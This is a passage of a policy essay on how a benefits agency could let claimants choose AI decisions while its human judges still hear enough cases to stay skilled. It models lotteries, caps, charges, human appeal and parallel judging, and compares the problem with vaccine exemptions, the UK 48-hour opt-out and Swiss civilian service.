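The argument is weaker against a right meant to preserve a group's ability to judge its own affairs. Adams-Prassl's alternative still requires skilled people to hear challenges and to take over when the AI is suspended, and those people would need some way to get practice.

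## Opt-outs that might leave the collective capacity intact

People who check an AI, hear challenges to it and take over when it fails can get the practice they need without a ban on opt-outs. In the appeals example, the judges need about 18,000 cases a year, so up to 82,000 of the 100,000 claimants could use the AI. The judges run short only if more claimants want it. If 90,000 did, only 10,000 cases would reach the judges by choice, 8,000 fewer than they need.

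The table compares six designs in such a year.

| Design | What the dissenting member gets | What the group keeps | Who pays | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on opt-outs | An AI decision, until the places run out | At least 18,000 human cases | People who apply late | The places go to the quick and well advised |
| Lottery | A 91% chance of an AI decision | At least 18,000 human cases | The 8,000 people who lose the draw | Someone in urgent need loses the draw |
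| Charge | An AI decision, at a price | A budget for judges, but not necessarily enough cases | Everyone who opts out | Poor claimants cannot afford it |
| Opt-outs for some kinds of case | An AI decision if the case is of a permitted kind | Every case of the other kinds | Dissenting members with the wrong kind of case | People dispute which kind a case is |
| AI decision with human appeal | An AI decision, and a judge if they lose and want one | The last word on disputed refusals | Taxpayers | Less accurate judges overturn correct decisions |
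| Parallel judging | An AI decision | Practice, but no authority over the case | Taxpayers | Judges stop taking the exercise seriously |

### Caps and lotteries

Under the simplest cap, the agency accepts the first 82,000 requests for the AI and refuses the rest. If requests arrive evenly, the places run out around the end of November, and everyone who appeals in December gets a judge. This is unfair to people who happen to lose their benefit late in the year, and bad for the judges, who would have too few cases for eleven months and then receive all 8,000 extra ones in about a month.

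A lottery spreads the refusals over the whole year. The agency picks 8,000 of the 90,000 at random and sends them to judges:

chance of refusal = 8,000 ÷ 90,000 ≈ 8.9%

extra wrong decisions = 8,000 × (0.15 − 0.08) = 560 a year

A full ban would send all 90,000 to judges and cause 6,300 extra wrong decisions. The lottery gives the judges enough practice while causing less than a tenth as many. Even if every claimant wanted the AI, each would have only an 18% chance of being refused.

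Before the draw, the lottery treats everyone who wants the AI alike, raising each person's risk of a wrong decision by only about 0.6 percentage points, but afterwards 8,000 people face the full 7-point increase and the others face none. Jury service also burdens people by chance, but a juror usually loses a few days, while an unlucky claimant may lose an income. Oscar, the invented claimant who sees no value in the judges, could accept that nobody had singled him out and still object to bearing a higher risk for the sake of something he does not want.

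The agency could make the draw fairer by exempting people who might lose their homes before anyone corrected a mistake. If 10,000 of the 90,000 qualified, everyone else's chance of refusal would rise from 8.9% to 10%. When a selected claimant loses, the agency could also run the AI on the case and ask a second judge to review it if the AI would have allowed the appeal. The judges would still get their practice, and the claimants would regain some of the lost accuracy. If the agency paid compensation instead, at the earlier rate of about $470 each, it would spend roughly $3.7 million a year.

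A random draw also includes simple calculations, which newcomers need and which people who choose a judge seldom bring. It gives those people some protection too, because a judge who doesn't know which claimants chose to be there has less reason to take that choice as a sign of dishonesty.

An agency that cared most about training might not want a purely random draw. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how people and AI agents should share work, recommends tracking the progress of junior staff and giving them tasks just beyond what they can already do. Weighting the lottery towards such cases would train judges faster, but a claimant with an instructive illness would be more likely to be refused an opt-out than one whose case needs only a routine calculation. The agency could reduce that unfairness by drawing cases at random first and then matching them to judges.

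The selected cases build skill only if judges decide them without help. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, mention several ways institutions already protect practice, such as AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before someone may use AI, and rules that make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. In their economic model, a firm that wants only a fallback for when its AI fails gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn. If workers can leave for a rival, the firm may favour its better workers, who value the chance to build their skills. An agency that feared losing experienced judges to law firms might similarly give them the interesting cases and leave newcomers with too little practice.

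Evidence that a modest reserve of human work is enough comes mainly from models. In a simulation in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more of their capability than people without that rule. The 20% measures something different from the 18% in the appeals example, because the simulated people each do a fifth of their own work unaided, whereas the agency would employ fewer judges who did all of theirs unaided. The simulation also has little data behind it, since its rate of skill loss in medicine comes from the inconclusive Polish colonoscopy study.

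### Charging people who opt out

A charge for opting out lets everyone who wants the AI have it and helps pay for the judges. In the earlier example, the judges' fixed costs are $30 million a year, each human case adds $200, and the ministry pays $800 per human case. With only 10,000 human cases, the judges would cost $32 million and the ministry would pay $8 million. To cover the $24 million gap, each of the 90,000 people who opted out would have to pay about $267.

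By the earlier estimate, the AI's accuracy is worth about $930 on average to a claimant who qualifies for the benefit, so many people would gain from paying. But someone who has just lost a benefit may not have $267. The agency could deduct the charge from the benefit of those who win, but if 60% won, each winner would have to pay about $445.

The charge also fails to solve the main problem, which is keeping the judges in practice. The money would keep 120 judges employed, but with 10,000 cases they would hear about 83 each, far below the 150 they need. A high enough charge would push another 8,000 people back to the judges, mostly those who could least afford to leave. It would then work as a cap on opt-outs that sent the poorest people to the less accurate decision-maker.

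Taxes are a better way to fund the judges. The missing $24 million comes to $12 a year for each of the two million people in the scheme, including those who want human judges and would otherwise contribute nothing extra.

### Opt-outs for some kinds of case

The agency could let people opt out of human judgment for calculations but reserve questions about personal circumstances for human judges. This matches most people's preferences, but it would still impose a human judge on people who want the AI because it is impersonal.

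Suppose that the 90,000 who want the AI include 38,000 with calculations and 52,000 with appeals about personal circumstances. In the earlier example, judges get 9% of the calculations and 19% of the other appeals wrong. An AI with error rates of 2% and 12% would match the overall figure of 8%. Its error rate would be 7 percentage points lower than the judges' in both groups, so keeping the 52,000 appeals with judges would cause 3,640 extra wrong decisions a year. The judges would hear 62,000 cases when they need only 18,000 to preserve their skill, which makes this design much worse than a lottery for that purpose.

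Reserving appeals for human judges makes more sense if the group wants people to interpret its rules. Even then, the group could reserve only those appeals about illness or hardship that raise a new question, like the one about fishing crews' income. It could even let the AI decide those appeals and put the general question to a panel of judges, whose ruling would bind the AI in later cases. The claimant would get the AI decision they asked for, and the group would still settle what its rule means.

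Somebody has to recognise which questions are new. If the AI sorts the appeals, it controls which ones the judges see, and an unusual appeal that it mistakes for routine may never reach them. The judges would need to read a random sample of the appeals the AI had classed as routine.

### AI decisions with a human appeal

A right to human intervention like the one in European data protection law could give judges a lot of practice. At the rates assumed earlier, 40% of the 90,000 claimants who chose the AI would lose, and half of those would ask for a judge. The judges would then hear 18,000 appeals on top of the 10,000 cases that came to them directly. Nobody would face a judge unwillingly, and the judges would have enough work as long as at least 22% of the losers appealed.

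Review by judges could make the decisions less accurate. If the judges decide these cases afresh with their usual 15% error rate, review improves accuracy only if more than 15% of the disputed decisions were wrong. Suppose the AI wrongly refused 10% of the 18,000 people who appealed, and the judges' mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The judges would correct 1,530 of the 1,800 wrongful refusals but overturn 2,430 of the 16,200 correct ones. Claimants would benefit, but at $10,000 each, the new wrongful awards would cost the public $24.3 million.

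Requiring judges to identify an error in the AI's reasoning before reversing its decision would reduce these mistakes, but it would also encourage them to defer to the AI. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites research showing that people who use an imperfect decision aid follow its bad advice and miss problems it doesn't flag. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. The agency could instead have the judge reach a view before seeing the AI's reasons, and ask for a second opinion only when the judge and the AI disagreed.

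Judges who hear only appeals also see a skewed sample of the AI's decisions, because nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received. A judge could spend years correcting harsh decisions without learning that the AI was too generous to people who wrote fluently. The group would have to send judges some awards too, at least as an audit.

### Judges who decide in parallel

Judges could also write non-binding rulings on some of the AI's cases, working through the same files while the claimants get the AI's decisions. Supplying the missing 8,000 cases this way, at $200 each, would cost $1.6 million a year. Claimants would get 560 fewer wrong decisions than under the lottery, at a cost of about $2,900 for each one avoided. That seems cheap when a wrongful refusal costs a claimant $10,000.

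It is less certain that judges would learn as much. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls having people shadow AI agents one of the "more passive solutions" and favors giving them real tasks. A judge who knows that a ruling will have no effect may skip the third medical letter. A claimant who already has an answer has little reason to attend a second hearing, so the judge might get practice at reading files but not at questioning people.

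Gan and Gan are more open to substitutes. They suggest that simulations, independent diagnosis or specially designed exercises might replace routine work. They cite a review in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific medical skills better than traditional clinical training. They think each profession has to test whether exercises reproduce the full range of real cases. Parallel judging has an advantage over invented exercises because it uses real cases and the judge can learn afterwards what the AI decided and why. The agency could raise the stakes by having a senior colleague mark some of the judge's rulings.

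Even if parallel judging preserved human skill, it would not preserve human authority over the case. If the judge would excuse a missed deadline because of a parent's illness and the AI would not, the AI's ruling stands and the parent loses the benefit, even if the judge has the better argument. The group would keep authority over the system as a whole, because it could respond to such disagreements by changing the AI's rules or switching it off. But if the judge's ruling could also change the result, the parent would no longer have the purely AI decision they chose.

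The suitable design therefore depends on what the right protects. A group that wants judges only as a reserve should try parallel judging first, because it adds expense without reducing accuracy, and use a lottery if tests show that the judges are losing their skill. A group that wants people to have the last word could accept AI decisions with a human appeal. It would need the lottery, or some reserved cases, only if it believed that people should sometimes decide even when the claimant is content with the AI. None of the six designs gives all members the same decision-maker, so a group that considers this necessary for equal standing has to refuse all opt-outs or send everyone to the AI.

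### Vaccine exemptions

Vaccination is the best-known shared good with a threshold. An infection spreads if each infected person passes it to more than one other. Epidemiologists write R0 for the average number of people whom one case would infect if nobody were immune. If a share p of the population is immune, one case infects R0 × (1 − p) people, and this falls below one when p exceeds the herd immunity threshold:

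herd immunity threshold = 1 − 1/R0

Estimates of R0 for measles usually range from 12 to 18, which puts the threshold between about 92% and 94%. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97% of people, so coverage has to reach roughly 95% to 97%. That allows 3% to 5% of people to go unvaccinated, including those who cannot have the vaccine for medical reasons.

The United States has used up its room for vaccine opt-outs. According to the August 2026 update of CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024), 92.4% of kindergartners had the measles vaccine in the 2025–26 school year. Exemptions from one or more vaccines rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in a year and exceeded 5% in 24 states. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) adds that medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–20,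 so the growth comes from parents who object for nonmedical reasons.

Judging by these figures, a national limit on opt-outs can miss much of the problem. About 155,000 kindergartners had an exemption, but about 280,000 had no record of completing the measles vaccine, so many must have missed it without formally opting out. Similarly, if judges quietly asked a chatbot to draft the decisions in half of the 18,000 cases the agency counted as human, the agency would officially meet its target while the judges lost practice. National averages also hide local gaps. Measles can spread through one school in a well-vaccinated country, and one regional appeals office could run out of cases while the scheme as a whole had plenty.

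Measles vaccination differs from the appeals system in how many people can safely opt out and who bears the risk. Measles vaccination can withstand perhaps one opt-out in twenty, while the appeals system can withstand four in five. Parents who refuse the vaccine endanger their own child and may endanger classmates, whereas a claimant who chooses a more accurate AI lowers the risk of a wrong decision and only withholds a case from a judge. The strict limits that measles may justify therefore lend little support to strict limits on AI decisions.

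States have also tried making exemptions harder to get. *Liberty, Fairness and the 'Contribution Model' for Non-medical Vaccine Exemption Policies* (Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu, 2017) discusses a policy called "Inconvenience", which requires parents to attend an education session and fill in an application. Mark Navin and Mark Largent defend this policy and prefer it to "Eliminationism", which allows no non-medical exemptions. An inconvenient procedure might discourage people who do not care much about opting out. In a benefits office it would also discourage people who are ill, read poorly or cannot take a morning off work, however much they wanted the AI.

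### The 48-hour week

British law has limited the average working week to 48 hours since 1998, but most workers can agree to work longer. Under the government's guidance on *Maximum weekly working hours*, the agreement must be voluntary and in writing, an employer cannot sack anyone for refusing, and workers can cancel it with up to three months' notice. The law sets no limit on how many people may opt out.

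*The Impact of the Working Time Regulations on the UK labour market* (2014), a review by the government's business department (BIS), reports a 2011 survey in which 32% of workplaces had at least one employee who had opted out of the 48-hour limit on the average working week, and 15% had opt-outs from every employee.

In a 2004 survey, 21% of those who had signed an opt-out felt some compulsion from their employer, although the sample was small. The Trades Union Congress, which represents British unions, estimated that about a quarter of people working long hours faced some compulsion, but BIS describes the polling behind that estimate as limited. Both figures are weak, and in both cases a large majority did not report pressure. More than half of those working over 48 hours wanted to keep the opt-out.

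Barnard, Deakin and Hobbs (2003), in *Opting Out of the 48-Hour Week*, studied 13 employers and found that most gave new staff the opt-out form with their other paperwork. One investment bank made the opt-out a standard term of its contracts, and all its staff had opted out. At an engineering firm, 85–90% had signed although nobody was working more than 48 hours at the time. Pressure could also come from colleagues. A hospital's personnel director said that some operating theatre staff wanted shorter hours but felt they would be letting the others down.

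A benefits agency that saves money on every AI decision has a similar reason to collect opt-outs. It could put the form at the bottom of the benefit application, where people would sign it long before they had anything to appeal. It would be safer to have an independent adviser offer the choice after the agency had refused the benefit. The choice would apply only to that appeal, and the waiting times for a judge and the AI would be equal.

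Barnard and colleagues also found that the opt-out weakened the law's effect on everyone. Employers who could ask workers to sign had less reason to reorganise work. At a food manufacturer, where one subsidiary had a standard week of 57½ hours, a director admitted that tired workers were unproductive. The company thought losing the opt-out would help it negotiate a change. An agency might similarly use opt-outs to avoid fixing slow hearings or careless judging.

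But the 48-hour limit mainly protects each worker's own health, and it doesn't fail once a certain number of workers opt out. Employers can also reward long hours with pay and promotion, while an agency has no lasting relationship with most claimants. Even with the opt-out, the number of employees working more than 48 hours fell by 15% between 1997 and 2013, and BIS think the law probably contributed.

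### Alternative service for conscientious objectors

Some countries with conscription let people who object to military service do civilian work instead. Switzerland introduced this option in 1996. Le News' *Swiss vote to restrict civilian-service alternative for young men* (2026) recounts that until 2009, applicants had to convince a panel that their objection was genuine. The country then replaced the panel with a simpler test, under which anyone can switch if they are willing to do civilian service for one and a half times as long as the military service they have left.

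The government came to think that too many people were switching for convenience, especially soldiers with little service left. Someone with 20 days remaining had to do only 30 days of civilian service. In June 2026, voters approved a minimum of 150 days by 1,690,343 votes to 1,531,878 (La Télé, *Les Suisses votent oui à 52,5% à la réforme du service civil*, 2026). The change will affect everyone with fewer than 100 days left. Supporters argued that the reform would protect the army's readiness, while opponents thought it penalised people with sincere objections.

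The army's readiness is a collective capacity too, and the Swiss tried to preserve it by making the opt-out more burdensome instead of abolishing it. *Conscientious Objection to Vaccination* (2016) argues similarly that parents who refuse vaccines on grounds of conscience should make an appropriate contribution to society in return. In the appeals system, a contribution in kind would work better than a charge. Claimants who chose the AI could let judges use their files for parallel rulings and spend an hour answering a trainee's questions. The agency would need only 8,000 such hours a year to make up the shortfall. For most people this would be a much smaller burden than a 7-point higher risk of losing their income, and it would give judges practice at questioning people, which they cannot get from files alone.

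Unlike a conscientious objector, who asks to be excused from a duty that the state imposes on everyone in the same position, a claimant has no duty to come before a judge. The agency therefore has no reason to test whether a wish for the AI is sincere. Wanting fewer mistakes is a good reason to choose the AI, and so is convenience if the judges have enough cases. Extra burdens on people who opt out make sense only when they replace something that the judges need. An agency that imposed them merely to discourage people would be punishing them for a reasonable choice.

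### Who should set the limit

Nearly everyone who knows enough to set a cap on opt-outs has an interest in the result. The agency saves money if the cap is high, and the judges keep their jobs if it is low. Letting all the members vote on the cap creates a different problem, because people who want human judges anyway can vote for a strict limit without giving up anything themselves.

One alternative is to make decisions about personal data collectively. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing some website consent notices with "consent assemblies". An independent body would choose members at random while ensuring that the group resembled the population. Members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the question, and then accept the use of data, reject it or set conditions. Kyi and colleagues advise sending regulators only recommendations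 that at least 75% of members support. Regulators could decline to follow them but should explain why.

In the appeals example, an assembly of 100 members might include 70 who want human judges for their own cases and 30 who want the AI. The 70 would need at least five of the others to reach the 75% required to recommend a ban, which is a useful protection for dissenting members. But if 90 wanted the AI, they could recommend abolishing the judges without persuading anybody else. If neither side reached 75%, the result would depend on the interim rule, which someone would have to choose before the assembly met.

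Kyi and colleagues also propose separate assemblies for groups with special concerns, whose decisions would apply to the people they represent. This works when a decision mostly affects the group that makes it. An assembly of dissenting members, however, might well let all of them opt out, and the loss of cases would affect everyone else. It would be better if dissenting members and people who depend on a human hearing both advised the main assembly and had a right to a published answer.

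The assembly should decide what the judges must be able to do, and leave experts to work out how many cases that requires. Ordinary members can decide whether people should be able to take over the whole system or only its hardest cases, but they are no better placed than anyone else to guess whether a judge needs 100 or 200 appeals a year.

The proposal is untested, and Kyi and colleagues illustrate it with two fictional cases. They report that existing citizens' assemblies usually reach high levels of agreement, but those assemblies mostly advise on general policies. Agreement may be harder when some members would face a higher risk of losing money they need.

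### Changing the limit as AI improves

A fixed cap would soon be out of date, because each case the group reserves for judges does more harm as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate fell from 8% to 2%, sending 8,000 people to judges by lottery would cause 1,040 extra wrong decisions a year instead of 560. Parallel judging would still cost $1.6 million, so it would become the better value.

The agency would also be more tempted to let its judges' skill decline. Gan and Gan show why with a model of an organisation that uses people and an automated system to detect errors. The organisation chooses how much human skill to maintain by weighing the expense against all the harm from missed errors. With the least accurate of three systems, it detects 86.8% of errors while the system works and 75.0% when the system first breaks down. With the most accurate system, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%.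 Skilled people add little while the most accurate system works, so the organisation saves money by letting them lose practice, and its total costs are lower even after counting the breakdowns.

These results come from a model, not measurements, but they are a good argument for setting a minimum directly. In the same model, a rule that people must always be able to detect at least half of the errors adds nothing to costs with the two less accurate systems and about 15% with the most accurate one. A group that reviewed its cap only by comparing costs would probably relax it just when the rule began to matter.

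The group also needs a margin, because it cannot train new judges overnight. Gan and Gan give an example in which 10% of skill disappears in each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect. An organisation must then start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the skill it needs. If the agency lost a tenth of its judging capacity each year and new judges took four years to become useful, it would need about 165 judges to be sure of having 120 at the end of the gap:

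human cases needed = 165 × 150 = 24,750 a year

If 90,000 people wanted the AI, the agency would have to refuse 14,750 of them by lottery, giving each a 16.4% chance of refusal. A steady intake of trainees would reduce the margin, so the agency could spend money on training instead of refusing more claimants.

Other professions already have rules for keeping people in practice. Gan and Gan describe how licensed operators of American nuclear reactors must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months and pass an operating test every year. Those who work too few shifts must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Regulators have been less careful about flying by hand. In 2013 the US aviation authority encouraged airlines to give pilots more manual practice, but three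 years later government auditors found that the authority could not say how often pilots flew manually.

An agency could similarly test its judges by having them decide, without AI, cases for which an expert panel had already determined the correct result. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct decisions can show whether people are far below a demanding standard, but is too small to detect a loss of skill over one period. To detect that loss, the agency would need to pool results from many judges or compare results over several years.

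The limit should rise or fall with the results. If judges with 100 cases a year did as well as those with 150, the group would need only 12,000 human cases for its 120 judges, and the lottery would need to select 2,000 people instead of 8,000. If judges failed the test despite having enough cases, more refusals would not obviously help, and the agency should first look at how it trained them.

A review should also ask whether the group still needs so many judges. Gan and Gan point out that when a system fails, an organisation can sometimes wait, suspend a service or use a second system. The agency might pay benefits provisionally for a month while engineers repaired the AI, or keep a separately built AI in reserve. If these precautions worked, a group that valued judges only as a fallback could let more people opt out. A group that valued human authority would still have to decide which cases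 people should judge.
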